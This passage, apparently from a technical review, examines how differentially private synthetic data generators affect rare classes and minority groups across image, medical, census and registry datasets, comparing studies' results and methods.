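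Their use of logistic regression as the classifier is another limit. It learns one weight per pixel for each digit, which makes it stable but poor at recognising unusual forms, so it would probably miss the loss of a rare way of writing an 8. DP-WGAN is also a weak representative of DP-SGD. It was at chance on balanced digits at ε = 0.5, while a convolutional network trained on digits from the diffusion model of Dockhorn and colleagues reached 86% at ε = 0.2.

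### Later experiments

Later researchers repeated the rare-8 experiment with stronger GANs. *PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) cut the 8s by a range of factors and trained GS-WGAN, a GAN that uses DP-SGD. Accuracy on the 8s fell steadily as they became rarer. This is better evidence for a gradual effect of class size than Ganev's two levels, though the study's standard budget is a weak ε = 10.

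Kim and colleagues also made subgroups by rotating some of the digits, so that there was a minority class and, within each class, a minority group. They compared image quality with and without privacy, using Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better):

| Subgroup | No privacy | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class, majority group | 28 | 96 |
| Majority class, minority group | 56 | 155 |
| Minority class, majority group | 44 | 90 |
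| Minority class, minority group | 64 | 101 |

The subgroup that is in the minority both ways deteriorated the least, by both difference and ratio. It was also the worst before privacy, so it had less quality to lose. Privacy did not make the group sizes more unequal either. They were slightly closer to equal at ε = 10 than without privacy, but the change was smaller than the variation between runs.

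Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, discarding majority records from imbalanced financial tables until the two classes were equal. One of their generators was DP-TVAE, a private autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct records). They tested it on a table of 10,000 bank customers, 20% of whom had closed their accounts. Without privacy noise, 14.6% of the synthetic records belonged to that class. The share was 0.34% at ε = 1 and zero at ε = 5 and 10.

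A weaker guarantee made the loss worse. This may be because clipping suppresses the minority class at every budget, while the heavier noise at ε = 1 occasionally produces a few minority records by accident. When Zuo and colleagues balanced the classes, the collapse disappeared and every generator kept the classes close to equal. Together with the experiments that make a class rare, this is strong evidence that class balance in the training data controls whether a fragile generator loses a class.

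Balancing the classes did not always make the data more useful. Zuo and colleagues also tested it with DP-CTGAN, a private GAN for tables that had kept the minority class without balancing. At ε = 1, balancing lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on DP-CTGAN's data by 1% to 5% on all six tables. This is probably because discarding majority records leaves less data to outweigh the same privacy noise. The results with balanced data come from one training run per setting, so the individual figures are rough, though accuracy fell on every table.

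All of these generators are GANs, autoencoders or graphical models. Diffusion models now produce the best private images, but no published study appears to have made a class rare on purpose and then trained a private diffusion model. The closest study, by Archbold and colleagues, uses face photographs in which some groups are naturally rarer than others, so its results again mix the effects of rarity and difficulty.

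*An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) ran this experiment without differential privacy. It trained a diffusion model on 100 cats from CIFAR-10 and used it to add 900 synthetic cats to a training set of 100 real cats and 1,000 dogs. This raised a classifier's average accuracy over the two classes by about 5.5 points, compared with 1.1 points for repeating the 100 real cats. But 47% of the diffusion model's cats were suspiciously close to one particular training image. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would prevent a model from reliably copying single photographs, so a private version would have to learn what the 100 cats have in common.

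## Uneven groups in photographs and medical images

Real photograph collections are naturally uneven because some kinds of people and some diseases are uncommon. These collections make it hard to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, but they can still show whether rarity predicts the damage from privacy in data that people might want to share. Archbold and colleagues tested this with private diffusion models trained on photographs of faces.

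### A face generator at two budgets

Their generator is a latent diffusion model. One network compresses each image into a much smaller array of numbers, the diffusion model learns to remove noise from those arrays, and another network turns the result back into an image. *DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train such a model privately. The method first trains the whole model on public images, then uses DP-SGD on the sensitive images to adjust only the component that encodes the label and the attention layers, through which the label influences the image. This cuts the number of privately trained parameters by roughly 90%.

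Archbold and colleagues pre-trained their model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then fine-tuned copies of it on two collections, each at three privacy settings (no privacy, ε = 10 and ε = 1). CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. FairFace contains 108,501 photographs labelled by race (seven groups), gender (two) and age (nine). The rendered faces had no labels, so the model could learn what a face looks like from public data but had to learn what "eyeglasses" or "aged 60 to 69" means from the private photographs.

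The researchers generated the synthetic faces from the labels of the original photographs, so every group kept its original share. This rules out the size distortion seen in older GANs. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the synthetic faces and tested it on real ones.

Their main metric is ROC-AUC, the same ranking measure that the PATE-GAN replication used for card fraud. For glasses, for example, it is the chance that the classifier scores a random face with glasses higher than a random face without them, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike per-class accuracy, ROC-AUC does not depend on the classifier's threshold for predicting "yes", so over-diagnosing a rare group cannot inflate it.

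| Collection | Measure | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ROC-AUC | 0.891 | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| | Accuracy | 85.3% | 79.4% | 69.3% |
| | Fréchet Inception Distance | 10.1 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
| FairFace | ROC-AUC | 0.872 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| | Accuracy | 59.3% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| | Fréchet Inception Distance | 12.2 | 31.2 | 62.4 |

At ε = 1, the classifiers trained on synthetic faces were barely better than guessing. Their 69.3% accuracy on CelebA overstates their performance because most faces lack most of the attributes, so a classifier can often be right by predicting that an attribute is absent.

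At ε = 10, FairFace lost about three quarters of its margin above chance, while CelebA lost about a quarter. Archbold and colleagues attribute the difference to FairFace's greater variety of head poses, backgrounds and lighting. FairFace also has about half as many photographs as CelebA, which weakens the signal relative to the same privacy noise.

### Does rarity predict the loss?

For each group, Archbold and colleagues divided the drop in ROC-AUC under privacy by the non-private score to get a relative drop. They measured the correlation r between a group's frequency and its relative drop. An r of −1 would mean that the drop shrinks in a perfectly straight line as groups become more common, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The p-values come from randomly shuffling the data to see how often chance produces a correlation as strong.

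| Collection | ε | Correlation between frequency and drop | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| CelebA | 1 | −0.11 | 0.72 |
| FairFace | 10 | −0.73 | 0.006 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The FairFace result at ε = 10 is the best evidence so far that rare groups lose more in a private diffusion model. A correlation of −0.73 means frequency accounts for about half of the variation in the drops. With only 18 groups, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.9.

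The 18 groups also come from three tasks. The two genders average 50% of the faces each, the seven races 14% and the nine age bands 11%. If gender is easier to preserve under privacy noise than age, that alone would produce some of the correlation. Computing the correlation separately within race and within age would help to check this, although with only seven and nine points.

The CelebA results at ε = 10 are the best evidence against a general rule that rare groups do worse under privacy. The average ROC-AUC was still 0.789, which left plenty of room for rare attributes to score lower than common ones, but on the whole they did not. One possible reason is that none of CelebA's attributes is rare in absolute terms. Even the least common, baldness, appears in about 4,500 photographs.

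### When no gap is left to measure

On FairFace, the link between rarity and loss disappeared when the budget tightened from ε = 10 to ε = 1. This need not mean that strong privacy spreads its costs more fairly. The average ROC-AUC at ε = 1 was 0.514, so nearly every group must have been close to chance, and groups that have all lost nearly everything cannot differ much. An invented example shows the pattern:

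| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, no privacy | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ROC-AUC, ε = 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ROC-AUC, ε = 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Relative drop at ε = 10 | 17% | 36% |
| Relative drop at ε = 1 | 42% | 41% |

At ε = 10, the rare group's drop is twice as large as the common group's. At ε = 1 the drops are almost equal, because the common group's performance has fallen about as low as the rare group's. The ε = 1 results alone would suggest that rarity had no effect. Across a full range of budgets, the gap between the drops would widen as privacy tightened, peak somewhere in the middle and then close.

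When privacy lowers a group's ROC-AUC to the floor of 0.5, the relative drop depends only on how well the non-private generator did for that group. If the group's ROC-AUC was A without privacy, the relative drop is (A − 0.5)/A. A group that started at 0.95 loses 47% and a group that started at 0.75 loses 33%, however many photographs each had. So when every group is at the floor, a correlation between group frequency and relative drop measures only whether common groups were easier to recognise without privacy.

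CelebA's average of 0.548 was slightly above the floor and could hide large differences between attributes. The average would be the same if five attributes scored 0.88 and the other 35 scored 0.5.

The floor at ε = 1 does not come from the privacy guarantee itself. In the best-case calculation for DP-SGD, a group needs only about four images for its pull to match the noise over a whole training run at that budget, and the bald celebrities have about 4,500. Other generators also do much better on the same photographs when the task is simpler. In *DPImageBench*, a classifier trained on a private GAN's images to tell men from women reached 80.4% accuracy at ε = 1.

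The choice of layers to fine-tune may explain part of the collapse. Gong and colleagues privately fine-tuned all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, using a compact form of update, and classifiers trained on the resulting images reached 13.3% accuracy. Leaving out the layers in the middle of the network raised this to 69.7%. Archbold and colleagues used a different model but also fine-tuned its attention layers throughout. A better choice of layers might improve the ε = 1 results enough to show whether rare groups lose more at that budget.

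### Common attributes that lose heavily

Archbold and colleagues also point to groups that lost a lot despite being well represented. On CelebA, these are people who are smiling, wearing a necktie or wearing eyeglasses. "Well represented" fits smiling best, since nearly half of the faces smile. Only about 7% wear glasses and about 7% a necktie, but each group still has roughly 13,000 or more photographs, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the losses.

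The examples from FairFace are people aged 20 to 29 and Latino or Hispanic people. Each group makes up more than 15% of the collection, and its ROC-AUC fell by more than 20%. These drops are less striking given that the average for the whole collection fell by 32% at ε = 10, so a drop of 20% would be smaller than average.

Their tentative explanation is that some attributes occupy a small part of the image. Glasses and a smile each affect a few patches of the face, while age or hair may show across much of it. Noise that spoils a few patches can therefore hide a smile but leave enough evidence of age elsewhere. The images were only 64 pixels square, so a mouth covered very few pixels. The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by measuring how much of the image each attribute affects and comparing that with the loss.

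A simpler possible explanation is that glasses and smiles are easy to recognise in ordinary photographs, so their scores start near perfect and have the most room to fall. Comparing attributes with similar non-private scores would separate this effect from that of image area.

If frequency explains only part of the loss, balancing the synthetic images may not equalise the results. *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2021) examined how balanced private synthetic images affect the fairness of classifiers. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), who studied private tabular data in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, cite that work as evidence that private synthetic images can widen the gaps between subgroups. They attribute the gaps in image tasks largely to class imbalance, an explanation that fits the FairFace results at ε = 10 much better than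 the CelebA results.

### One generator per setting, many photographs per person

Archbold and colleagues trained five classifiers for each setting and reported a spread of at most 0.012 in ROC-AUC. That spread covers only chance variation in the classifiers, because all five learned from images made by the same generator. A second generator, trained with different random noise, might lose neckties and keep glasses. Berrada and colleagues found that accuracy on individual classes varied widely between private classifiers that differed only in their random seed, so the results for single attributes are less reliable than a pattern across 18 groups.

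CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, about 20 each, and the privacy guarantee protects one photograph at a time. By group privacy, ε = 1 per photograph allows a person's 20 photographs together to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, which amounts to no guarantee for the person. By the same rule, ε = 1 per person would require ε = 0.05 per photograph, and the ROC-AUC of 0.548 would probably fall even closer to chance.

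A privacy guarantee that protected people instead of photographs would also change which groups count as small. At 20 photographs each, the 4,500 pictures of bald celebrities would come from about 230 people, and a mode within that group, such as bald men with beards, might come from a few dozen. Guarantees for single images are still normal in this field, and Gong and colleagues say they adopt one because earlier work did.

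### Private synthetic medical images

Few studies of private medical data report results by disease or patient group. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, concludes that fairness has been studied much less than overall performance. It also reports that models often fail to converge or lose accuracy sharply when ε is about 1. Chest X-ray and CT classifiers tolerated privacy noise fairly well, but classifiers for tissue slides and skin images were more vulnerable, largely because the datasets were smaller or the images more varied.

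Two-class results from *FedDP-PALD* (2026) show why per-class figures are useful. The method lets several institutions build a generator together without pooling their records. The generator produces compressed codes for medical images instead of the images themselves. At ε = 4, classifiers trained on 2,500 synthetic codes per class had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two per-class accuracies) of 81.3%. They correctly identified 100% of positive cases but only 62.7% of negative ones.

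Privacy may not be the main cause of that imbalance. Classifiers trained on codes from real images had almost the same F1 score (which combines precision and recall on the positive class), so they may have over-diagnosed too. Much of the other damage came after the privacy step. The method releases a noisy statistical summary of the codes, then trains a diffusion model on samples from that summary. This training uses no further privacy budget, but ROC-AUC was 0.944 for data drawn directly from the summary and 0.882 after the diffusion model. Comparing only real and private synthetic data would attribute both the imbalance and this drop to privacy.

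Some medical results are near chance even under weak privacy guarantees. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* reports that DP-SGD reaches 12.3% accuracy on the blood-cell images of BloodMNIST at ε = 3 and 14.1% at ε = 10, while random guessing among the eight cell types gives 12.5%. Accuracy is nearly constant because the classifier learned almost nothing at either budget, so its accuracy cannot show which cell types the generator lost.

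Gong and colleagues found that synthetic retinal scans and tissue images were poor even without differential privacy, so such data would be of little use for comparing how much privacy worsens results for different diseases.

Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, trained three kinds of class-conditional generator on retinal scans and on CT images of organs. As they increased the noise in DP-SGD, the GAN and the diffusion model lost less usefulness than the variational autoencoder. They estimated ε by comparing the likelihood of a minority-class image under two trained models. Minority classes are a sensible place to look for leaks because a model has few examples to learn them from. But an estimate from one chosen image is not a formal guarantee, so their noise levels cannot be converted directly into the privacy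 budgets used elsewhere.

Evidence about patient groups comes mostly from classifiers trained directly on real images. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) evaluates chest X-ray classifiers at ε of 1 or less on 120,068 radiographs from five collections, by finding and by demographic group. The same breakdown would work for classifiers trained on synthetic X-rays. Researchers report in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that private training did not systematically worsen ROC-AUC on chest X-rays. This is reassuring about DP-SGD, but it does not cover the extra step of learning to generate images.

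In private synthetic medical data, differences between patient groups are clearer in text. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024), classifiers learned to assign diagnosis codes from synthetic clinical notes. The performance gap between racial and ethnic groups was larger with notes from a generator trained at ε = 8 than with notes from a non-private one, while the gap between genders was small in both cases. The private notes were also less varied. Terms and names from the real records appeared in 16,271 distinct contexts in the non-private synthetic notes, 10,312 at ε = 8 and 8,934 at ε = 4. The comparison between patient groups excluded those with 100 or fewer test examples, so it does not cover the smallest ones.

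## Uneven groups in tabular records

When a group loses accuracy in private face images, the cause is hard to identify because nobody can list the patterns a neural network can learn. Graphical models for tables are easier to examine because the graph shows which columns the model links, so a researcher can work out whether the model can represent a group's real pattern. Andrey and colleagues used this to separate the harm that privacy does to small groups from harm that would happen anyway.

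Their definition of disparate impact compares groups by the change in usefulness when synthetic data replaces real data. For group k, this change is:

Δₖ = u(f(synthetic data), testₖ) − u(f(real data), testₖ).

Here f is whatever the user does with the data, such as training a classifier; testₖ is a set of real records from the group; and u scores the result on those records. f can also leave the data unchanged, in which case u compares the synthetic records directly with the real ones.

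### Models that are too simple and numbers that are too noisy

Approximation error occurs when the model cannot represent a group's real pattern. Suppose a survey has ten white respondents for every Black one, and 40% of the white and 20% of the Black respondents have a degree (invented figures). If the model's graph has no link between race and education, every synthetic person has about a 38% chance of having a degree, which is the overall rate. That is 2 points too low for white people and 18 points too high for Black people. The error is ten times as large for the smaller group because the overall rate is mostly the larger group's rate.

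Estimation error occurs when a model could represent a pattern but is fitted to inaccurate numbers. Sampling error in a group's percentages shrinks with the square root of the group's size. Privacy noise is the same size for every count, so the error it adds to a percentage shrinks in direct proportion to the group's size. A group a tenth as large has about three times the sampling error and ten times the error from privacy noise.

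The choice of graph can also introduce errors. Most of these programs build the graph greedily, adding the link that looks best at each step, and private versions add randomness to each choice. A link that matters only to a small group improves the overall fit only slightly, so the program may never add it.

### Artificial populations with one disadvantage at a time

To test these explanations, Andrey and colleagues created artificial populations in which they controlled every pattern. Each had 40,000 records with six yes-or-no columns, one of which marked the group. They drew ten sets of probabilities and reused them in four settings, so that only the marked group's size and complexity changed. The table shows the results with no or very little privacy noise.

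| Setting | Marked group's share | Most columns that any column in the marked group depends on | Which group had the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 | Varied from one example to the next |
| Fewer records | 10% | 2 | The small group, with every method |
| More complex | 50% | 3 | The complex group, with methods too simple for it |
| Both | 10% | 3 | The small, complex group, by the widest margin with those simple methods |

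MST, which uses a tree, was too simple for the complex group, as was a version of GreedyBayes (a non-private relative of PrivBayes) limited to two dependencies per column. Without privacy, AIM treated the groups about equally when they differed only in complexity. But when the complex group was also small, AIM did worse on it than on a small group with a simple structure. The researchers suspect that AIM chose a graph that suited the majority and was too simple for the minority.

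Privacy noise widened the differences in two ways. When the marked group was small, both AIM and PrivBayes favoured the majority. AIM at ε = 1 also harmed the complex group when the two groups were equal in size, which non-private AIM did not do. This is probably because noise led AIM to choose the wrong links, which do more damage when the true structure is complicated. PrivBayes did not have this problem. The privacy budget made no visible difference to MST, whose errors came almost entirely from its simple tree.

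At ε = 10 and 100, a built-in feature of AIM ended training early on these small tables. The results were less accurate and less even than at ε = 1, despite the weaker privacy guarantee. Results from a single ε can therefore reflect the software's behavior as much as the effect of privacy.

### Census records

The researchers then used real records from the American Community Survey. They kept white and Black respondents from the five most populous states, nearly 490,000 people, with about ten white respondents for every Black one. They trained each generator on 80% of the records, which included roughly 18,000 Black men and 18,000 Black women. At these sizes, the privacy guarantee does not require a generator to hide anything about the groups as a whole.

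To measure the mismatch between synthetic and real data, they took every pair of columns (such as education and occupation), tabulated it for one group in both datasets, and calculated the percentage of records that would have to move to another cell for the tables to agree. These are the averages over all pairs, so lower is better:

| Generator | ε | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
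|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1 | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| AIM | 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| AIM | no privacy | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| PrivBayes | 1 | 5.72 | 5.81 | 16.12 | 14.99 |
| PrivBayes | 100 | 3.93 | 4.42 | 14.31 | 13.74 |
| MST | 1 | 7.85 | 7.19 | 16.32 | 16.59 |
| MST | no privacy | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |

At ε = 1, AIM's mismatch is about three times as large for Black people as for white people. Without privacy the ratio is about three and a half, so privacy noise cannot be the main reason for the gap.

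The figures for Black people are better at ε = 1 than without privacy, but the table does not show that noise helps them. To run AIM without privacy, the researchers had to change how it chooses links and disable one of its features, so the two versions differ in more than noise. They also capped the number of tables that AIM could measure. The safer conclusion is that removing the noise did not close the gap.

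Part of the gap is due to chance, since percentages vary more in small groups even with a perfect generator. But the best models in the study reduced the mismatch for Black men and women to below 3 points, so chance can explain at most about 3 of the 8 to 12 points.

The model's simplicity explains much of the rest. When the non-private GreedyBayes could link each column to four others instead of two, the mismatch for Black men fell from 15.6 to 10.1. For MST, going from ε = 1 to no privacy changed no group's mismatch by more than 0.3. In PrivBayes, a smaller ε both adds noise and makes the model simpler, because the program then allows only smaller tables of linked columns.

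### Losses in predicting income

A classifier trained on these synthetic records to predict income level shows a much smaller gap between groups. The numbers below are losses in ROC-AUC compared with training on real records, in hundredths, so 1.20 means a fall of 0.012.

| Generator | ε | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
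| AIM | no privacy | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| PrivBayes | 1 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| MST | 1 | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| MST | no privacy | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |

Moving AIM from no privacy to ε = 1 caused losses of between 0.43 and 0.48 hundredths for white men, white women and Black women, and 0.70 for Black men. The loss from privacy is therefore small and fairly even. With PrivBayes at ε = 1, the four losses were almost equal, although the mismatch was nearly three times as large for Black people. The patterns that PrivBayes got wrong for Black people were apparently not the ones that predict income. MST harmed women more than men, whatever their race.

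The ranking of groups also depends on the metric. With AIM at ε = 1, balanced accuracy fell by 1.3 points for white men and 0.8 for Black women, the smallest drop of any group. By ROC-AUC, Black women had lost more than white men. Andrey and colleagues conclude that users should evaluate synthetic data on their intended task, but data holders often release such data because they do not know what it will be used for.

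### A separate model for each group

If a single model chooses links that suit the majority, one remedy is to give each group its own model. Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the privacy budget to estimate group sizes with added noise and the other 99% to train a separate generator on each group's records. Each generator can use the full 99% because each person belongs to only one group and so affects only one generator.

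At ε = 10 this helped all four groups, but at ε = 1 the results were mixed. These figures are for Black women with AIM. The mismatch rows cover tables of two, three and four columns, and the last row is the ROC-AUC loss in hundredths.

| Measure | One model, ε = 10 | Separate models, ε = 10 | One model, ε = 1 | Separate models, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 8.10 | 4.59 | 8.80 | 8.51 |
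| Three columns | 15.27 | 12.62 | 16.53 | 17.99 |
| Four columns | 26.86 | 25.19 | 28.69 | 31.17 |
| ROC-AUC loss | 1.27 | 0.75 | 1.91 | 2.71 |

Separate models help at ε = 10 because race and sex no longer need links in the graph. The generator for Black women learns their education rate directly from their records, so it cannot replace that rate with the overall one. But each separate model learns only from its own group's records. If education and income are related in much the same way for everyone, a single model can estimate the relationship from about 390,000 records. The model for Black women has only 18,000, so the same amount of noise is about 22 times as large relative to the number of records. For a group of white men or women, it is only about twice as large.

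At ε = 1, separate models lose more from not sharing information than they gain. The researchers conclude that separate models do worse than a single one in this range. Separate models give slightly better results for pairs of columns, but worse results for larger combinations and for the classifier, especially for Black people.

Separate models did not always help, even when noise was unimportant. With MST and no privacy, they cut the two-column mismatch for Black men from 16.0 to 6.9 but raised the ROC-AUC loss from 0.080 to 0.162. The researchers suggest that the separate models missed information useful for predicting income that the single model had captured. Synthetic records can therefore match the real ones more closely on pairs of columns and still be worse for training a classifier.

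### High earners among women

These census results are for whole groups, and a group's overall score can hide the loss of a class within it. Pereira and colleagues give a clear example from the Adult census records, where the high earners among women are a rare class within a smaller group. There are roughly 1,200 of them among 32,561 people. The researchers generated synthetic records with PrivBayes at ε = 10 and 0.1, trained a logistic regression on them and measured the share of real high earners that it found, averaged over ten runs:

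| Training data | High-earning women found | High-earning men found |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 41% | 53% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 43% | 49% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 0.1 | 12% | 27% |

Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 10 to ε = 0.1 lowered recall by 31 points for women and 22 points for men. Women lost almost three quarters of their starting recall, and men lost less than half. At ε = 0.1 the guarantee requires a generator to hide only about ten records, so most of this loss comes from the method.

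The same study included two private GANs built with QUAIL, a technique that combines a private generator with a private classifier. At ε = 0.1, one had almost equal recall for women and men (24% and 22%), but its ROC-AUC was about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so the near-equal recall had no practical value.

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness*, compared seven generators on the same records at ε between 0.5 and 10. They report that accuracy usually fell less for women than for men. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, a test of fairness methods on private synthetic tables, summarise the study as showing that generators built on noisy tables of counts tend to preserve accuracy within groups. The accuracies at ε = 5 support that summary, but the classifiers' predictions show a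 serious problem:

| Training data | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Women predicted to be high earners | Men predicted to be high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 92.4% | 80.4% | 5.5% | 24.4% |
| MWEM-PGM | 90.9% | 77.9% | 4.2% | 20.9% |
| MST | 91.4% | 75.6% | 3.2% | 11.5% |
| PrivBayes | 89.2% | 70.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| PATE-CTGAN | 89.2% | 69.5% | about 0 | about 0 |

MWEM-PGM is a graphical model fitted by repeatedly measuring the tables it currently reproduces worst, and PATE-CTGAN is a private GAN for tables. In the real data, 10.9% of women and 30.3% of men are high earners, so a classifier that predicts low earnings for everyone is about 89% accurate for women and 70% accurate for men. PATE-CTGAN led to such a classifier. Because the classifier gave no one a positive prediction, it scored perfectly on statistical parity, a fairness measure that compares how often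 each group gets a positive prediction.

With PrivBayes, accuracy for women fell by only 3 points, but the classifier predicted high earnings for only 0.4% of women, so it can have found at most about 4% of the high earners among them. This happened even though 26.5% of the women in the PrivBayes data were high earners, more than twice the real share. Ganev and colleagues also observed this inflation of small groups, and in both cases the extra records did not help the classifier recognise the class.

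MWEM-PGM came closest to the real data on every measure in the table except women's accuracy, where MST was half a point closer. This is good evidence that a well-chosen graphical model can preserve a rare class under a weak privacy guarantee. Pereira and colleagues do not report this breakdown at ε = 1 or below.

### Gaps that open and close

Both studies also used COMPAS, a set of records on US defendants, to predict who would reoffend. With PrivBayes at ε = 0.1, the classifier correctly cleared 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 64% with real records. For white defendants, the figure fell from 78% to 63%. The larger drop for Black defendants, 24 points compared with 15, cannot be due to a shortage of records, because they outnumber white defendants in this dataset.

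The researchers changed labels in the data until a classifier trained on it cleared 69% of both Black and white defendants. With PrivBayes at ε = 10, the rates were 57% for Black defendants and 83% for white defendants, a gap of 26 points. At ε = 0.1 they were 50% and 52%, and the gap shrank to 2 points because the classifier was close to guessing for everyone.

That gap may be an artifact of the experiment. In the 2021 study, the PrivBayes classifier on this modified data predicted reoffending for 59% of Black and 30% of white defendants at ε = 10. The 2023 study found a difference of only 6.5 points at ε = 5, although it used the same PrivBayes software and also averaged ten runs.

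### Testing on synthetic records

Many recipients of synthetic data have no real records to test on, so they will usually test on held-out synthetic records, which can completely hide the loss of a class. In the 2023 study, DP-CTGAN produced almost no high earners of either sex at ε = 5. A classifier trained on its records was 99.9% accurate for both sexes on other synthetic records, because nearly all of those records were low earners. On real records, it was 88.9% accurate for women and 69.3% for men.

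Testing on synthetic data can also make a classifier look worse than it is. A classifier trained on PrivBayes data had a ROC-AUC of 0.846 on real records and 0.544 on synthetic ones, so someone testing on synthetic data would have rejected a useful classifier. MWEM-PGM and MST gave similar results on both. A user who does not know how the generator behaves cannot tell which case applies, so the data holder has to check the rare classes before release. Any figures it publishes from that check also need privacy protection.

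### Single unusual records

In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested whether one unusual record in the training data improves predictions for similar people. They picked five outliers, such as people with a rare attribute, and five similar test records, and generated synthetic data with and without each outlier. With PrivBayes at ε = 1, including the outlier made almost no difference to the predictions, as expected from Feldman's argument about memorisation.

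The non-private version of the generator also lost most of the benefit. A graphical model summarises the table as counts, which one record barely changes. The comparison suggests that for single records the type of model may matter as much as the noise, though five outliers are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

### A national birth registry

*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes a private synthetic table of real people that Israel's Ministry of Health published in February 2024. Hod and Canetti knew of only one other such release, a dataset on human trafficking from the International Organization for Migration and Microsoft. The Israeli table represents births in 2014 with 165,915 synthetic records and has six columns: month, mother's age, number of births she has had, week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex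 and weight.

Hod and Canetti generated their data with PrivBayes, using a total budget of ε = 9.98. They first tested their methods on public US birth records and found that an ε of 1 or less did not give good enough data. Only set-ups using PrivBayes had at least a 10% chance of passing their quality checks; the GANs they considered did not.

The designers deliberately removed many rare cases, although the privacy guarantee does not require them to disappear at this budget. They left out twins and other multiple births, about 4.6% of the total, partly so that each record would represent one newborn. They also dropped incomplete, extreme or implausible records, which made up less than 1.5% of the single births. These included babies under 500 grams and mothers under 20 who had given birth more than three times. Some such records are typing errors, but a 19-year-old can have a fourth child.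 The designers also applied most of the rules on combinations of traits to the synthetic births, so the released table cannot contain such a mother at any privacy budget.

The ministry also required that no row in the table be unique, even though the rows are synthetic. To meet this requirement, the designers made each combination of values appear at least two or three times. If the minimum is two, the program deletes a random half of the rare combinations that appear only once and duplicates the rest, which keeps the total number of births the same. This step adds nothing to the formal guarantee, which already covered the data. Hod and Canetti call the requirement "face privacy", meaning that the data should look private to the people in it.

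The main quality check limits the error in any table of counts to 1% of all births, or about 1,660. The largest error in the released data was 0.44%, or about 730 births. A combination of traits with 700 real births could therefore be missing from a table without the error exceeding even 730.

A separate check covers rare values in a single column, such as mothers aged over 44, but not combinations of columns. It compares the real and synthetic counts, which differed by a factor of at most about 1.28. Hod and Canetti had proposed dropping the check because it needed so much noise, but the ministry's staff insisted that users needed it. The check used 0.30 of the 0.99 privacy budget that each attempt allotted to quality checks.

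The data is accurate for larger groups. Average birth weight was off by at most about 29 grams across groups such as babies born before 37 weeks or mothers aged 35 and over. The designers considered a column for population group but left it out because many values were missing, so users cannot compare the quality of the data across Israel's population groups. According to the documentation, the accuracy checks do not cover tasks such as searching for anomalies.

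## Attempts to protect minority classes

If a class disappears from the synthetic data at ε = 1 and a different procedure restores it at the same ε, the privacy guarantee did not cause the loss. Remedies for lost classes can therefore also test what caused the loss, but only if they keep ε the same, and some popular ones weaken the guarantee a great deal.

### Discarding records from the larger groups

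The simplest remedy is to balance the training data. Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, using census and court records and four generators: MST, and QUAIL combined with each of DP-CTGAN, PATE-CTGAN and MWEM, the method on which MWEM-PGM builds.

Their procedure, multi-label undersampling, sorts the training records into four cells by protected attribute and outcome (high-earning women are one cell). It then discards records at random from the three larger cells until all four are the same size. The researchers trained each generator with and without this step, ten times at every whole-number ε from 1 to 8. They fitted a logistic regression to each synthetic dataset and tested it on real records.

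Without undersampling, the three QUAIL generators often underrepresented the smallest cell. Classifiers trained on their data also tended to have wider gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. On census income data, the gaps averaged nearly twice those of classifiers trained on real records. Undersampling brought the smallest cell's share close to 25% and narrowed the gaps, and F1 scores barely changed. MST kept the smallest cell at almost exactly its real share without undersampling.

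This is good evidence that the shrinking came from how the three generators train, since ε was nominally the same with and without undersampling. It is weaker evidence about strong privacy, because the lowest ε was 1 and the researchers pooled the results for all eight values of ε. They also measured gaps between groups, which can narrow without any improvement for the worse-off group. MST's good results should also be treated with some caution, because a classifier trained on its data predicted far too few high earners in tests by Pereira and colleagues.

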